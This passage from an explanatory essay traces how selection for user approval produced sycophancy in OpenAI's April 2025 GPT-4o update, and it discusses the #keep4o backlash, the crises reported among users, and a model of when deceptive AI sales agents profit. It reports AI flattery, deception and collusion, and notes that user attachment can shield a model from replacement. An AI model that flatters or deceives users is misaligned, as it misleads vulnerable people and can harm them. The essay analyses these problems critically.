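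In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had this problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how it happened, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, then tried the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH inside the company, and they were more likely to come back to it every day. The company released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to praise people and keep them talking.

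This was breeder selection, with users' approval as one of the breeder's criteria. Approval had also shaped the model earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it gave more weight to the favourable user trials than to its testers' doubts.

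The public reacted differently from the trial users. One person asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Within three days of the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. But the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The complaints had led OpenAI to remove the most blatant flattery, but a milder kind remained. Users might find flattery about their own plans harder to recognize than praise for a soggy cereal cafe.

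Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how often flattery was the cause, since some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. But they show that a trait that looked like a modest improvement in user satisfaction can carry serious risks.

### The model that users wanted back

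In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was less flattering and challenged delusional ideas more often, and experts considered it safer. Some users said GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI made the old model available again to paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these feelings were among hundreds of millions of users.

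OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though most people used the free version of ChatGPT and didn't have that choice. The protests continued. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Some users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). These users could imitate GPT-4o's manner but couldn't copy the model, because OpenAI had not published the weights.

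GPT-4o lost this contest, but some of its traits survived. OpenAI said feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the language of replicators and interactors, the interactor was gone, but some of the replicators it carried passed to its successors. This inheritance would not appear in a history that recorded only which models stayed in service.

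The attachment may not have been a mistake. Wu argues that people had built up something of real value through long use, and that a newer model does not necessarily replace it. A warm manner can help someone write a novel or get through a bad week. But attachment protects a model from replacement whether or not the model is good for the people attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of several GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its removal. This can happen even if the model does not want to survive.

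### What works against deception

Markets can reward good work as well as flattery, exaggeration and collusion. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to struggle wherever buyers check what they receive. Checking is easiest when a right answer is easy to recognize, as with software that must pass tests. It is much harder with advice about a marriage or a pension, and a user who enjoys hearing that she is right has little reason to check.

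The law can make a seller pay for harm that customers miss or can't put right themselves. El and Zou note that Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, which could cover the invented silicone in the pitch for the watch case. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. But lawsuits are slow and usually require someone to show who caused the harm, which would be difficult for the friend who never got an apology. The law is also less settled for flattery than for false advertising. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update discusses areas that may need further scrutiny or oversight.

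Regulators and companies could also design the markets in which agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes economies of AI agents that people create on purpose from those that arise spontaneously, and considers how far each kind should be sealed off from the human economy. The designer of such a market can require every agent to have a lasting identity and post a bond, but nobody can impose those rules on a market that arises spontaneously.

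A bad reputation can make a company change its product faster than a court can. Public ridicule got the April update withdrawn within days. That pressure was missing from the experiments on sales pitches and contract bids, where buyers could not warn each other. But a reputation for honesty helps a seller only if buyers care about honesty, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back were complaining about the company's safer product.

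Developers can also choose a trait directly, whatever users prefer. After the April update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. GPT-5 is some evidence that this kind of intervention can work.

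Developers who do this face competition too. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company was under "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by making its product more useful or more flattering.

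### When honesty pays

The combined effect of these forces depends heavily on how often buyers discover a lie and what happens to the liar afterwards. Suppose an AI sales agent works for 20 weeks. An honest agent earns 4 a week, or 80 in total. A lying agent wins more customers and earns 6 a week until a buyer catches it. The table shows what a liar earns on average under three rules. Under the first, buyers hear about the lie and never deal with the agent again. Under the second, the agent misses one week and then its owner brings it back under a new name. The third adds a fine of 20 to the second, which the owner pays each time a buyer catches the agent.

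| Chance each week that a buyer catches the liar | No further sales | New name after a week | New name and a fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1% | 109 | 119 | 115 |
| 5% | 77 | 115 | 95 |
| 10% | 53 | 110 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 81 | −54 |

If an agent caught lying can never sell again, honesty is more profitable once the weekly chance of detection exceeds about 4.5%. If the owner can change the agent's name, the chance has to exceed 50%. The fine on the owner lowers that threshold to about 8%. An agent that can shed its reputation will therefore usually stay honest only if someone can find and fine its owner.

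The table is also based on the assumption that the person who discovers the lie decides whether to buy again. This is true of the customer with the watch case. With flattery, the user may be pleased with the product while someone else bears the harm. With collusion, buyers may notice that prices are high but have no other seller to turn to. In both cases, honesty towards customers can be profitable without giving the agent any reason to be fair to outsiders or to compete.

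Lying can spread even where honest agents earn more on average, if people copy the most successful agents. Under the first rule with a 5% chance of detection, an honest agent earns 80 and the average liar 77. But about 36% of liars escape detection for all 20 weeks and earn 120, and about half of all liars earn more than 80. A company that starts with ten honest agents and ten liars, and then copies the five highest earners, will mostly copy liars. Copying too early has a similar effect, because after five weeks the average liar has earned about 27 and an honest agent only 20. To favour honesty in this market, the company would have to wait long enough for buyers to detect the lies, and then compare the average earnings of honest agents and liars, including the liars already caught.
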